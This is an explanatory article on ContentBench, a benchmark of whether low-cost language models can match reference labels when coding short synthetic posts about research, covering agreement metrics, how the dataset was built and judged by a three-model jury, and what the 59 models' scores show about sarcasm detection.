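# ContentBench and whether cheap language models can replace human coders of text

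## Content analysis and the question ContentBench asks

ContentBench is a public benchmark that measures how closely cheap language models match a set of reference labels when they sort short texts into the kind of categories social scientists use, and how much that work costs. Michael Haman of the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague built it and described it in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, a preprint posted to arXiv on 23 February 2026. Haman tested 59 models. The best, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same label as a jury of three larger models on 99.8% of 1,000 synthetic posts, at about $5 per 50,000 posts.

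"Synthetic" means that language models wrote the posts. The jury was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and a post entered the benchmark only if all three gave it the same label. The scores and prices date from September 2025, when Haman ran the tests, five months before the paper appeared. On the project's website, ContentBench, the work is dated 2025 and has an earlier title, "Can We Trust Large Language Models for Content Analysis and Replace Human Coders?"

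### What human coders do

Content analysis is a research method that assigns texts to defined categories so that researchers can count and compare them. Assigning a category to a text is called coding, and the person or model that does it is a coder. Coders follow a codebook, a written set of category definitions and coding rules.

Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether people on social media mock psychology papers more often than physics papers. The sociologist collects a few thousand posts and writes a codebook with five categories, much the same as ContentBench's: sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions, and plain descriptions of a research procedure. Two assistants then code the posts separately. One post reads, "Eleven participants! Memory research can pack up and go home." The first assistant codes it as sincere praise and the second as sarcastic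 criticism. They discuss it and agree that it is sarcastic. The sociologist adds a rule to the codebook that praise for something a researcher would regard as a weakness counts as sarcastic criticism, and both assistants recheck the posts they have already coded. The sociologist can count the sarcastic posts in each field and compare the shares only after they finish.

Real codebooks make finer distinctions than this. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) includes the instructions given to coders of tweets about content moderation, the screening of users' posts by social media companies. A tweet discussing a platform's moderation rules counted as relevant. A tweet that Twitter had labelled "disputed" did not, because it was an example of moderated content, not a comment on moderation. That distinction would be hard to make with a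 keyword search, and a hurried reader might miss it.

The assistants in the example work apart so that their agreement can be used to test reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, treat agreement between independent coders as the key to reliability because it indicates whether the same instructions lead different people to the same data. If coders confer before they record a label, a match may show only that one persuaded the other. Discussion can still improve the final dataset, but reliability has to be tested on the labels recorded before it.

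This work is slow. At one minute per post, one coder would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to code 50,000 posts. A second coder would double the hours, and training and meetings would add more. Haman notes that research teams therefore often have two people code a subset, check that they agree well enough, and leave the rest to one person. Haman also argues that the expense has long limited which questions researchers could ask of large collections of text. Paying people to code doesn't guarantee usable labels either. Gilardi and colleagues tried to have people code news articles for stance, topic and policy frame (the angle from which a text presents an issue), but the attempt failed because nearly all the articles dealt with platforms' policies and actions and with criticism of them.

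### How researchers measure agreement

To score a coder, researchers need a reference label for each text, meaning the category they treat as correct. In a set of ten posts, for example, four might have the reference label "sarcastic critique" and six "genuine praise". A model might label all six praise posts and two of the sarcastic posts correctly, but label the other two sarcastic posts as praise.

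Agreement is the share of posts on which the coder gives the reference label. Here it is eight out of ten, or 80%.

That figure hides where the errors fall, and recall brings it out. Recall is the share of posts truly in a category that the coder puts there, with "truly" meaning, in practice, "according to the reference labels". The model's recall is 100% for praise and only 50% for sarcasm. Recall has a blind spot of its own, since a model that labelled every post sarcastic would reach 100% recall for sarcasm. Researchers therefore pair it with precision, the share of posts the coder put in a category that belong there. The F1 score combines the two:

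F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Category | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic critique | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Genuine praise | 6 of 6 = 1.00 | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 0.86 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the category scores, here 0.76. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives a rare category as much weight as a common one, which matters a good deal when studying the rare category. If 95 of 100 posts are praise and a model labels all 100 as praise, its agreement is 95%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

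Some matches also come about by luck, and luck goes further when one category dominates. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha of 0 means the labels are no more related to the texts than they would be by chance, and a negative alpha means the coders disagree more than they would by chance.

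*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, label ten items either 0 or 1. They agree on six, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their twenty labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − (0.4 ÷ 0.442), or 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen's 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

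The gap can be much wider in an unbalanced sample. Two coders might read 100 posts, very few of them sarcastic, and each mark five as sarcastic but pick entirely different ones. They still match on the other 90, so raw agreement is 90%. The chance of drawing two different labels from their 200 is only 0.095, because 190 of those labels are "not sarcastic". The observed disagreement, 0.10, is slightly larger, so alpha is −0.05. If each coder had marked half the posts as sarcastic and they had differed on ten, raw agreement would still have been 90%, but alpha would have been 0.80.

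Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five trained coders judged whether the tone of each of 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look like a loser or a winner. Their alpha was 0.76, which Hayes and Krippendorff called modest.

Haman reports agreement, macro-F1 and recall for ContentBench, but not alpha. How informative the agreement figures are still depends on the balance of categories. The core split, one half of the benchmark, has 500 posts divided evenly among the five categories. The other half, the hard-sarcasm split, contains only sarcastic critique. A model that labeled every post "sarcastic critique" would score 20% on the core split and 60% on the two splits combined.

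None of these measures can establish that a label is right, because two coders may share a misreading and a model may reproduce a mistake in the reference labels. In ContentBench, agreement means that a model chose the same label as the jury.

### How language models entered the work

Before chatbots, researchers who could not afford to have trained assistants code a whole dataset could have them code a sample and hire crowd workers to code most of the data. Crowd workers do small online tasks for low pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They were cheaper than trained assistants but often less careful.

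In the spring of 2023, Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with that crowd on 6,183 tweets and news articles. They gave the model the same codebook text that the crowd workers received, with no extra training or worked examples, and judged both against the labels of three political science students trained for the task. ChatGPT matched the students' labels more often than the crowd workers did, by about 25 percentage points on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about one thirtieth of the crowd's price.

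The paper defines accuracy as agreement with the students, counted only on texts where both of the students who coded them had chosen the same label. This excludes the texts that trained people found hardest to settle. Even on the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy in judging relevance, a choice between two options, ranged from 83% for tweets by members of the US Congress to 59% for a new sample of tweets from 2023. Gilardi and colleagues attributed the low figure to tweets about the suspension of particular users, a kind of case for which the prompt gave no example.

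They also measured consistency. Two students gave the same label 79% of the time, and two crowd workers did so 56% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT matched 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% at a setting that makes its output less random. This comparison favours the model, because two runs share the same training and are likely to repeat the same mistakes, while two students judge separately. Across the tasks, consistency and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.36).

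The study therefore gave strong evidence that a model could replace one cheap source of labels at lower cost and with better results. It could not show that the model was as good as the trained students, because it judged the model against their labels. But labelling with a model was cheap, and the practice spread. In July 2026, Desai, Card and Jacobs wrote in *Validating LLMs in social science* that researchers increasingly prompt language models to produce quantitative measurements of social concepts, by labelling data or simulating survey answers.

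### The gap the benchmark was meant to fill

The studies that followed reached mixed results, and Haman complains that they are difficult to compare. Suppose one team reports 90% agreement on tweets and another, using a different model and a differently worded prompt, reports 60% on newspaper articles. The texts, the prompt or the model could account for the difference, and the two results don't show which. Readers also can't tell from such studies how much models have improved from one year to the next.

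ContentBench gives every model the same posts and the same short prompt, which defines each category in one sentence. Differences in score then come from the models and the way their providers run them, though a differently worded prompt might raise or lower the scores. Haman accepts this limitation to keep the results comparable, and gives each dataset a version number so that later results can refer to exactly the same items.

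The other difference is that ContentBench reports cost alongside agreement. Most evaluations test what the best available model can do, but a researcher with 50,000 posts and a small budget needs to know what an affordable one can do. ContentBench therefore focuses on low-cost models, those whose lowest published input price is at most $0.15 per million tokens. (A token, the unit by which providers charge, is about three quarters of an English word.) Haman asks how much agreement these models reach, what it costs, and how much they improve on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Gilardi and colleagues used.

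Social science has had few benchmarks of this kind, and Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *BenCSSmark*. Social scientists have not traditionally used shared tests to accumulate knowledge, and many of their tasks have little commercial value. The hardest problem is that researchers often invent categories for a single study. Chatelain and colleagues cite a project on messages to politicians that needed to separate critical messages from hateful ones. No existing tool did this well, so the researcher built one. A model's high score on a standard task is therefore limited evidence of how well it will handle a new category.

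Two other projects have tried to build tests specifically for the field. *TextClass Benchmark* (González-Bustamante, 2024) ranks models on text classification across several domains and languages, using a continuously updated Elo rating like those used in chess. BenCSSmark combines 27 French-language datasets from actual social science projects, labelled by experts or research assistants, but legal and privacy concerns have kept the collection closed so far.

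Haman treats whether cheap models can replace human coders as a question for a growing suite of datasets and does not expect any single one to settle it. Some of these datasets could use reference labels from human coders. The first dataset, ResearchTalk, takes almost the opposite approach to BenCSSmark. It is open to everyone, and models both wrote its posts and set its reference labels, which Haman then checked by hand. The website has a quiz on 100 of the posts so that people can try the task, but the paper reports no scores from human coders.

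## How the posts were written, labelled and selected

ResearchTalk consists of 1,000 short comments on academic papers that do not exist. GPT-5 wrote half of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other half. Haman enforced this division so that the posts would vary in style. Every post had to pass the jury. For the hard-sarcasm split, an older model also had to misclassify the post first.

### How the models wrote the posts

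The writing prompt, which Haman's paper reproduces in full, requires a comment that would be hard for a standard language model to classify but easy for a human expert to understand. It lists the models' weaknesses to exploit as reliance on keywords, overly literal reading and a lack of common sense about the real world. A comment that uses words like "impressed" and "robust" about a weak result exploits all three.

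Most of the other instructions are meant to keep the posts believable. Each comment should make a single point about a plausible paper, in about 80 words of ordinary academic phrasing, with no hashtags, emojis or quotation marks. Any fault in the research should be small enough to appear in a real paper. The faults suggested in the prompt are a low correlation, a borderline p-value or a slightly too small sample for quantitative studies, and a subtle slip in logic for theoretical work.

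The prompt ends with the name of one category, and the model has to write "a perfect example" of it. Real comments often fall between categories. For example, a question may really be a complaint, or praise may come with a reservation. A model told to write a perfect example is unlikely to produce such comments, so this phrase probably kept most borderline posts out of ContentBench before any labelling began. Haman says the results apply to clearly classifiable cases and not to the full range of borderline ones.

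### Five categories in 54 words

The instructions for classifying a finished post are in a second, much shorter prompt, which was the same for the jury and all 59 tested models. It casts the model as an expert research assistant, defines each of the five categories in one sentence, and limits the answer to one label, with no "unclear" option. The writing prompt has its own definitions, which include details that the classification prompt leaves out.

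| Category | Definition in the classification prompt: the post... | Detail found only in the writing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic critique | "uses positive language with an ironic tone to express criticism" | The praise is exaggerated and the data are weak |
| Genuine critique | "presents a direct and non-ironic criticism of the paper" | The criticism is not adversarial |
| Genuine praise | "expresses straightforward and sincere praise for the paper" | The praise is plausible in context |
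| Neutral query | "asks a straightforward question for the purpose of clarification" | The question is not rhetorical |
| Procedural statement | "accurately describes a standard and valid scientific procedure" | The tone is neutral |

Procedural statements cover things like registering a study's plan in advance or calculating how many participants it needs.

The five definitions total 54 words. Haman kept them short to save money at scale, and notes that codebooks for human coders are typically pages long. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, collected three codebooks that political scientists had used in real projects. The one for protests in the United States has 608 words for eight categories, the one for political violence in Pakistan has 1,614 words for twelve, and the one for party manifestos has 3,910 words for 142.

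Longer definitions and more categories explain part of the difference. The typical definition has 14 to 28 words in the three codebooks and 10 to 12 in ContentBench. But the codebooks also give guidance on difficult cases. The Pakistan codebook, for example, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent. It then excludes cases where either side is a state force, such as a mob that beat police officers during a raid on a gambling den. That incident goes under "violent political demonstration", though a coder who had only the definition could reasonably have called it a riot.

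Codebooks grow this way partly because human coders ask questions. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith give examples such as whether labour strikes count as protests and how many people have to be present. Established codebooks differ. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another sets no minimum and includes such violence. Neither is wrong, because they serve different studies. Halterman and Keith worry that a language model returns a plausible label even when nobody has settled these points, so the researcher may never notice the gap in the codebook.

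ContentBench has a gap of this kind. Human coders would soon ask how weak a result has to be before enthusiasm for it counts as ironic. The writing prompt includes an instruction to look for a mismatch between the data and the praise, but the classification prompt mentions only an ironic tone, so a tested model has to infer that the mismatch is the clue. In the earlier example of the sociologist with two assistants, a disagreement over one post led to a rule to look for this mismatch. A research team using a language model could add that rule to the prompt, and some models that do badly on ContentBench might then do better.

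### The jury

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each labelled the post independently, using the classification prompt. Haman discarded the post unless all three labels matched. In the core split, the unanimous label also had to match the category requested in the writing prompt. This removed posts that missed their intended category. For example, if a model was asked to write sincere praise and all three classifying models labelled the result sarcastic, the post would be excluded from both categories. Haman continued until each category had 100 posts.

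According to the paper, the jury was unanimous on 500 of the 518 candidate posts (96.5%). The core split also contains 500 posts, so every unanimous label apparently matched the requested category, although the jury figure may already exclude unanimous labels that didn't match.

Haman takes the high pass rate as a sign that the category definitions are clear enough for the three models to agree. The instruction to write perfect examples is at least as likely an explanation. The jury rejected only 18 candidates from the core split, so its rejections can have had only a small effect on scores. If Haman had kept all 18, a model that got every one of them wrong would have scored at most about 3.5 percentage points lower.

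Two of the three models that labelled the posts also wrote them, so each post was labelled in part by the model that wrote it. Haman argues in defence that no model could settle a label alone, because the other two had to agree. This rule protects against one model's quirks but not against a misreading that all three share.

A research team coding real material can't throw away the cases its coders disagree on. *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Majumdar and Bestvater, 2026) describes how the Pew Research Center codes religious restrictions in 198 countries and territories. Five trained coders spend about four months answering more than 30 codebook questions for each country. Two of them review each law, policy or event independently and then reconcile any differences. Dropping a law because two people read it differently would distort that country's score.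 ContentBench can drop posts because they serve as test items and don't have to represent a population, but this means it doesn't test the cases that coders in a real project spend their meetings discussing.

The project's website, ContentBench, says that the jury labelled the posts in two independent runs and had to be unanimous in both for a post to be kept, whereas the paper describes one run. A second run would have made the rule somewhat stricter by removing posts on which a juror's answer changed between runs, but it is unclear how the 518 candidates fit into this version. The website also warns that the jurors score 100% by construction, because every post on which they disagreed was removed. None of the three jurors is among the 59 tested models.

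### The hard-sarcasm posts

The tested models did far worse on sarcasm than on any other category, so Haman built a second set of 500 sarcastic posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo first classified each candidate post using the same prompt, and Haman discarded those it correctly labelled "sarcastic critique". The rest went to the jury, and Haman kept only the posts that all three jurors labelled sarcastic critique.

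GPT-3.5 Turbo mislabelled every one of these posts, but three of the strongest models of 2025 agreed on all of them, so the posts are only difficult within limits. The split is also not a fair test of GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. Its score would be close to zero however well it handled sarcasm in general, because Haman had removed the posts it labelled correctly.

The paper reports no pass rate for either step, so readers cannot tell how unusual these 500 posts are. If GPT-3.5 Turbo got nine in ten candidates wrong, the split would be fairly typical of the sarcasm that the writing prompt produces. If it got only one in ten wrong, the split would contain the most deceptive tenth, and a model's score would be much weaker evidence of how it handles sarcasm in general. The number of posts the jury rejected would also be useful. The 96.5% from the core split may not apply here, because a post subtle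 enough to fool one model may well divide three others.

### Two posts that most models got wrong

The paper prints two sarcastic posts from the core split. One is about an invented study called "Two-Minute Mindfulness Before Exams Improves STEM Performance". GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it (the paper does not identify which) from the writing prompt, with "sarcastic critique" as the target. In the 76-word post, the speaker claims to be "deeply impressed" by a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test and credits the study with "sweeping curricular implications".

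A reader needs to know a little statistics to recognise the sarcasm. The post gives a p-value of 0.049, just below the 0.05 threshold under which researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the exercise had no effect. The post also gives an effect size, d, of about 0.08, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. By the usual rule of thumb, even 0.2 is small.

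The numbers are not quite as bad as they look, however. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that this rule of thumb, which comes from small laboratory experiments of the 1960s, misleads people about education. Kraft cites a review of 141 large education trials in which the average effect was 0.06. On Kraft's own scale, as summarised by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, anything from 0.05 to 0.20 is medium. An effect of 0.08 would be respectable for a two-minute exercise that costs almost nothing. It would also take a large study to detect. With students assigned individually to two equal groups, a p-value of 0.049 at that effect size implies roughly 2,400 students.

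An education researcher could therefore praise such a result sincerely. Sarcastic critique is still the natural reading, but that reading depends on the post's tone at least as much as on the size of the effect. The post describes the improvement as "consistently detectable", which is faint praise for something that is supposed to reshape policy, and it ends with praise for "marginal gains, carefully celebrated".

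All three jurors labelled the post as sarcastic critique. That matched the target label, so the post entered the core split, and it stayed there after Haman's own check. Haman ran the 59 models on it, and 11 gave the same label as the jury.

The other post is about an invented study of whether people who unconsciously copy each other's gestures work better as a team. Its sarcasm is much easier to spot. The post praises the result as exceptionally robust because it holds in every version of the analysis, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Participant 12 has the highest score for copying gestures. A finding that disappears when one person is removed is fragile, but the post congratulates the researchers on "the clarity of that boundary condition". The correlation is also weak, at 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

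Nobody who understood the point about participant 12 could mean this as praise, but only 12 of the 59 models gave the jury's label, one more than for the mindfulness post. Picking one of the five labels at random would have produced about as many correct answers, but the errors were not random. On both posts, every model that missed the sarcasm chose "genuine praise", as one would expect if the models relied on the complimentary words and gave little weight to what those words described.

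The website has a third example, about citrus scent in open-plan offices, and the three posts are very similar. Each opens with delight at a paper's title, reports a p-value just under 0.05 (0.049, 0.048 and 0.047), and uses "a model of" or "a masterclass in" near the end. The models seem to have followed the writing prompt's suggestion of borderline p-values. Three posts out of 1,000 are too few to show how common this formula is, but they raise the question of whether synthetic sarcasm resembles the kind people post.

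### Haman's check of the labels

After the jury had finished, Haman read all 1,000 posts, each around 80 words long, to catch obvious mismatches between a post and its label under the codebook definitions. Haman calls this a sanity check and states that it does not replace a traditional test of intercoder reliability. The paper does not report how many mismatches Haman found, if any.

The check is weaker than independent coding because Haman could see each label while judging the post. A reader can easily accept a plausible label even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. Haman's literature review cites an experiment in which seeing a model's suggestions changed how people labelled subjective material.

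*AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used a more demanding procedure to check a model's labels. Two people independently labelled 1,000 posts and disagreed on 399. A third person, who did not see the model's labels, settled all but 12 of these, which went into an "other/unclear" category. This rate of disagreement can't be applied to ContentBench, because posts in *AraCrypto-ML* could have several labels at once, which gives people more room to disagree. ContentBench has no disagreement rate of its own because only one person looked at the posts, and that person already knew the jury's answer.

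### Why the posts are synthetic and what comes next

Haman gives several reasons for not using real social media posts. The people who wrote them may not have consented to appear in a research dataset, platforms' terms of service may forbid republication, and European data protection law restricts what researchers can do with personal data. Republishing a post that identifies its author could also cause harm.

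Synthetic posts also let Haman control the categories, because a model can be prompted to write posts of each kind. In a sample of real comments on research, sarcasm might be rare and procedural remarks rarer still, so finding 100 of each could mean reading thousands of posts.

Haman also argues that building a dataset this way makes errors easier to interpret. In an ordinary project, one person often codes most of the texts alone, usually without recording reasons. When a model later disagrees with one of those labels, it is hard to tell which is wrong. ContentBench keeps only posts on which three strong models agreed, so Haman considers a disagreement more likely to be the tested model's error. This is reasonable for posts as plain as the one about participant 12. For the mindfulness post, which could conceivably be read as sincere, it depends more on the jury being right. Haman concedes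 that synthetic posts may not capture the full range of language and context found on real platforms.

ResearchTalk is meant to be the first of several "tracks", Haman's term for datasets on different subject areas. Haman mentions political discourse, media coverage and education as possible subjects, along with languages other than English. Outside researchers can also contribute tracks. Each track may set its reference labels differently, for instance with a panel of experts, several trained coders or crowd workers, as long as its creators document the method. Haman states that human reference labels are a goal for future tracks.

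None of these tracks appears to have been published yet. In May 2026 the ContentBench website still offered only the original 1,000 posts, with a notice that more information would be available soon.

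## What the 59 models scored and how to read it

The 59 models scored from 32.3% to 99.8%. Most of that spread reflects how well each model recognised sarcasm, because 600 of the 1,000 posts are sarcastic critique.

### How Haman ran the test

Haman gave every model the same prompt. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini models ran through those companies' own services. Most of the others, including Llama and Qwen, ran through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers.

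Haman set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. At that setting a model gives the answer it rates most probable, which makes results easier to repeat but can also make scores more extreme. Suppose a model reads 100 sarcastic posts and gives each a 60% probability of being "genuine praise" and a 40% probability of being "sarcastic critique". It would label about 40 of them correctly at a temperature of 1 and none at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, partly because doing so can change the score itself.

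Haman's choice is still sensible, since many researchers would use the same setting to code a dataset. But a model that scored close to zero on sarcasm may have detected some sign of it but slightly favored the wrong label.

The temperature setting probably did not apply to GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is supported, and the advice that follows is for GPT-5 Mini. Haman mentions no exception. If these two models ran at a temperature of 1, a second run could give somewhat different labels.

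They were also the only reasoning models in the test. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and Haman mostly avoided them because the length of that text makes costs hard to predict. The two GPT-5 models ran at "minimal" effort, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes as a way to get faster answers without extensive reasoning first. More reasoning might raise their scores, but it would also raise the cost of each label.

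### The leaderboard

The table below lists twelve of the 59 models. Haman published the overall agreement, macro-F1 and hard-sarcasm recall. The core agreement column is calculated from those figures.

| Rank | Model | Overall agreement | Core agreement (calculated) | Core macro-F1 | Hard-sarcasm recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.996 | 100.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.992 | 99.6% |
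| 5 | GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| 7 | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 96.8% | 0.968 | 100.0% |
| 11 | Gemma 3 27B | 97.1% | 97.6% | 0.976 | 96.6% |
| 13 | LongCat Flash Chat | 96.6% | 99.0% | 0.990 | 94.2% |
| 28 | Gemma 3 12B | 70.6% | 87.8% | 0.874 | 53.4% |
| 38 | GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 83.2% | 0.808 | 25.8% |
| 45 | GPT-5 Nano | 40.5% | 76.4% | 0.717 | 4.6% |
| 46 | Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | 76.4% | 0.742 | 4.2% |
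| 48 | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.4% | 78.8% | 0.723 | 0.0% |
| 59 | LFM 3B | 32.3% | 61.8% | 0.553 | 2.8% |

Twenty models agreed with the jury on at least 91% of posts. The top four all come from Google, which also made one of the jurors, and that connection may have helped them.

Within a family, larger models usually did much better. Google's Gemma 3 models with 27, 12 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 97.1%, 70.6% and 36.3%. GPT-5 Mini scored 58.5 points higher than the smaller GPT-5 Nano at the same effort setting.

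Size does not explain all the differences in score. The three entries for Mistral 7B Instruct all have about 7 billion parameters, but version 0.1 scored 37.3%, version 0.3 scored 66.5%, and an entry with no version number scored 80.5%. Newer models don't always score higher either. GPT-5 Nano, from August 2025, scored far below the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got 97.2%. A researcher who picks a model by its maker, size or release date could therefore end up with one that codes sarcasm very poorly.

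Some low scores may reflect invalid answers more than misread posts. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 has a core agreement of 62.6% but a core macro-F1 of 0.713. With equal numbers of posts in each category, macro-F1 is rarely that much higher than agreement. The most likely explanation is that the model sometimes returned something other than one of the five labels. Such an answer counts as a missed case but not as a false alarm in any category, so it lowers macro-F1 less than a wrong label does. A researcher could get valid labels for some of those posts by using a stricter prompt or asking again.

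### How the two splits combine

The core split and the hard-sarcasm split have 500 posts each, so overall agreement is the plain average of the two:

overall agreement = (core agreement + hard-sarcasm recall) ÷ 2

On the hard-sarcasm split, recall and agreement are the same thing, because every post there has the same reference label.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview matched the jury on 998 of the 1,000 posts, or 99.8%. It matched the jury on all 500 hard-sarcasm posts, so it must have matched it on 498 of the 500 core posts, or 99.6%.

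Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, matched on 403 posts. Its hard-sarcasm recall of 4.2% accounts for 21 of those matches, leaving 382 on core posts, a rate of 76.4%. The average of the two rates is 40.3%. Haman gives the model's core agreement as 76%, which is consistent with the 76.4% calculated here.

Llama 3.2 3B labelled about three quarters of the balanced set as the jury did, but almost none of the hard sarcasm, so its overall score of 40% does not mean that it mislabels three in five posts of every kind.

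A program that ignored the text and always answered "sarcastic critique" would score 60% overall. By Haman's published figures, 25 of the 59 models scored less than that, including GPT-4o-mini at 54.5%.

The second program never detects sarcasm but labels every other category perfectly. It would score 80% on the core split and 0% on the hard-sarcasm split, or 40% overall. Thirteen models scored below 40%, and GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B scored barely above it.

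On the core split, the program that always answers "sarcastic critique" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2 in that category, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Its F1 in the other four categories is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.07. LFM 3B, in last place with 32.3% overall, has a macro-F1 of 0.553. It is plainly better at coding mixed posts, although its overall score is little more than half the other program's.

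The program that never detects sarcasm would have a macro-F1 of about 0.73 if it labelled all the sarcastic posts as praise. Several real models have similar scores. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has a core agreement of 78.8%, a macro-F1 of 0.723 and a hard-sarcasm recall of zero. It seems to classify the four other categories well but to treat almost all sarcasm as sincere.

### Why the ranking mostly measures sarcasm detection

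Haman also reports recall for each category on the core split, averaged over all 59 models. Each category has 100 posts.

| Category | Mean recall | Median recall | Middle half of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic critique | 52.3% | 53% | 14% to 92.5% |
| Procedural statement | 93.1% | 99% | 92.5% to 100% |
| Genuine praise | 93.8% | 96% | 91.5% to 99% |
| Neutral query | 95.6% | 100% | 98% to 100% |
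| Genuine critique | 95.6% | 98% | 95% to 100% |

The models scored similarly except on sarcasm. At least half recognised every neutral query, and the model at the 25th percentile found more than 90 out of 100 posts in each of the four categories other than sarcasm. On sarcasm, the model at the 25th percentile found 14 out of 100, while the model at the 75th percentile found 92 or 93.

Sarcastic posts make up a fifth of the core split but, judging by the mean recalls, account for more than two thirds of the errors there. With the hard-sarcasm split included, they account for about 93% of all errors. So a model's place on the list depends mainly on how much sarcasm it caught.

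Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o-mini, for example, are 42.6 points apart overall. The hard-sarcasm split contributes 35.4 of those points and the core split 7.2. Some of that 7.2 must also come from sarcasm.

This emphasis makes sense for a stress test, but it makes overall agreement a poor forecast of performance on a collection with a different mix of posts. Suppose only 5% of a collection is sarcastic and the posts otherwise resemble ResearchTalk. If Llama 3.2 3B caught about 4% of the sarcasm in both splits, it must have labelled about 378 of the 400 other core posts correctly, or 94.5%. Its expected agreement on the new collection would be:

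0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 94.5% ≈ 90%

Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview would still be above 99%, so the gap between the two would shrink from almost 60 points to about 10. The small model would still not be safe to use, because a researcher studying the sarcastic posts would lose nearly all of them, and many would probably be labeled as praise.

The hard-sarcasm split also affects the ranking because it contains only sarcastic posts, so a model can't lose points there by mislabeling other posts as sarcastic. Llama 4 Maverick labeled all 500 of those posts correctly but missed 16 on the core split. LongCat Flash Chat missed 29 hard-sarcasm posts but only five on the core split. Llama 4 Maverick ranks seventh overall and LongCat thirteenth, but on the core split alone, LongCat ties with GPT-5 Mini for fourth and Llama 4 Maverick drops to seventeenth.

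This may be because Llama 4 Maverick is more likely to label a post sarcastic, which raises its score on one split and lowers it on the other. Haman does not publish counts of which labels each model confused, so readers cannot confirm this from the tables. Either way, core macro-F1 is a better guide than overall agreement for a project that needs to count sincere praise or criticism.

### The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo

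GPT-3.5 Turbo, Haman's baseline from the early studies, is not one of the 59 models. It reached 79.6% agreement on the core split, which is the fair comparison because Haman did not use the model's answers to choose those posts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 102 of the 500 posts differently from the jury, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview did so for two. This very large improvement for a cheap model supports Haman's argument that studies based on GPT-3.5 Turbo may no longer be a good guide to what low-cost models can do. It gives less reason to dismiss failures in those studies caused by vague codebooks or by texts on which people disagreed, because the jury filter kept such cases out of ContentBench.

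The improvement is also far from universal, with 19 of the 59 models scoring below GPT-3.5 Turbo by the calculated core agreement. Some of them, including GPT-5 Nano at 76.4%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini, a later cheap model from OpenAI, scored only 83.2%, so a research team that switched to it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have gained very little on these posts.

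GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost exactly 80%, which is what a program would get if it mislabeled every sarcastic post and labeled the rest correctly. Haman does not report the model's recall by category, but if it did as well as the average model on the other four categories, it identified only about 20 of the 100 sarcastic posts.

The way items were selected for the hard-sarcasm split guaranteed that this model would fail, so its score there can't be compared with the 100% that five newer models achieved.

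Selecting posts this way can also distort comparisons among the other models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 older language models and four standard tests. They used one model at a time to filter out the easy questions, then ran all 18 on the rest. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

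The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was built on the same underlying model as the one being tested, and none rose. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to select it.

ContentBench could make models that share GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors look worse than they are. Shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that some pairs nearly always chose the same one. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, did so on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

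The most common mistake is probably the same for most models on ContentBench too, since every model that missed the sarcasm in Haman's two printed examples chose "genuine praise".

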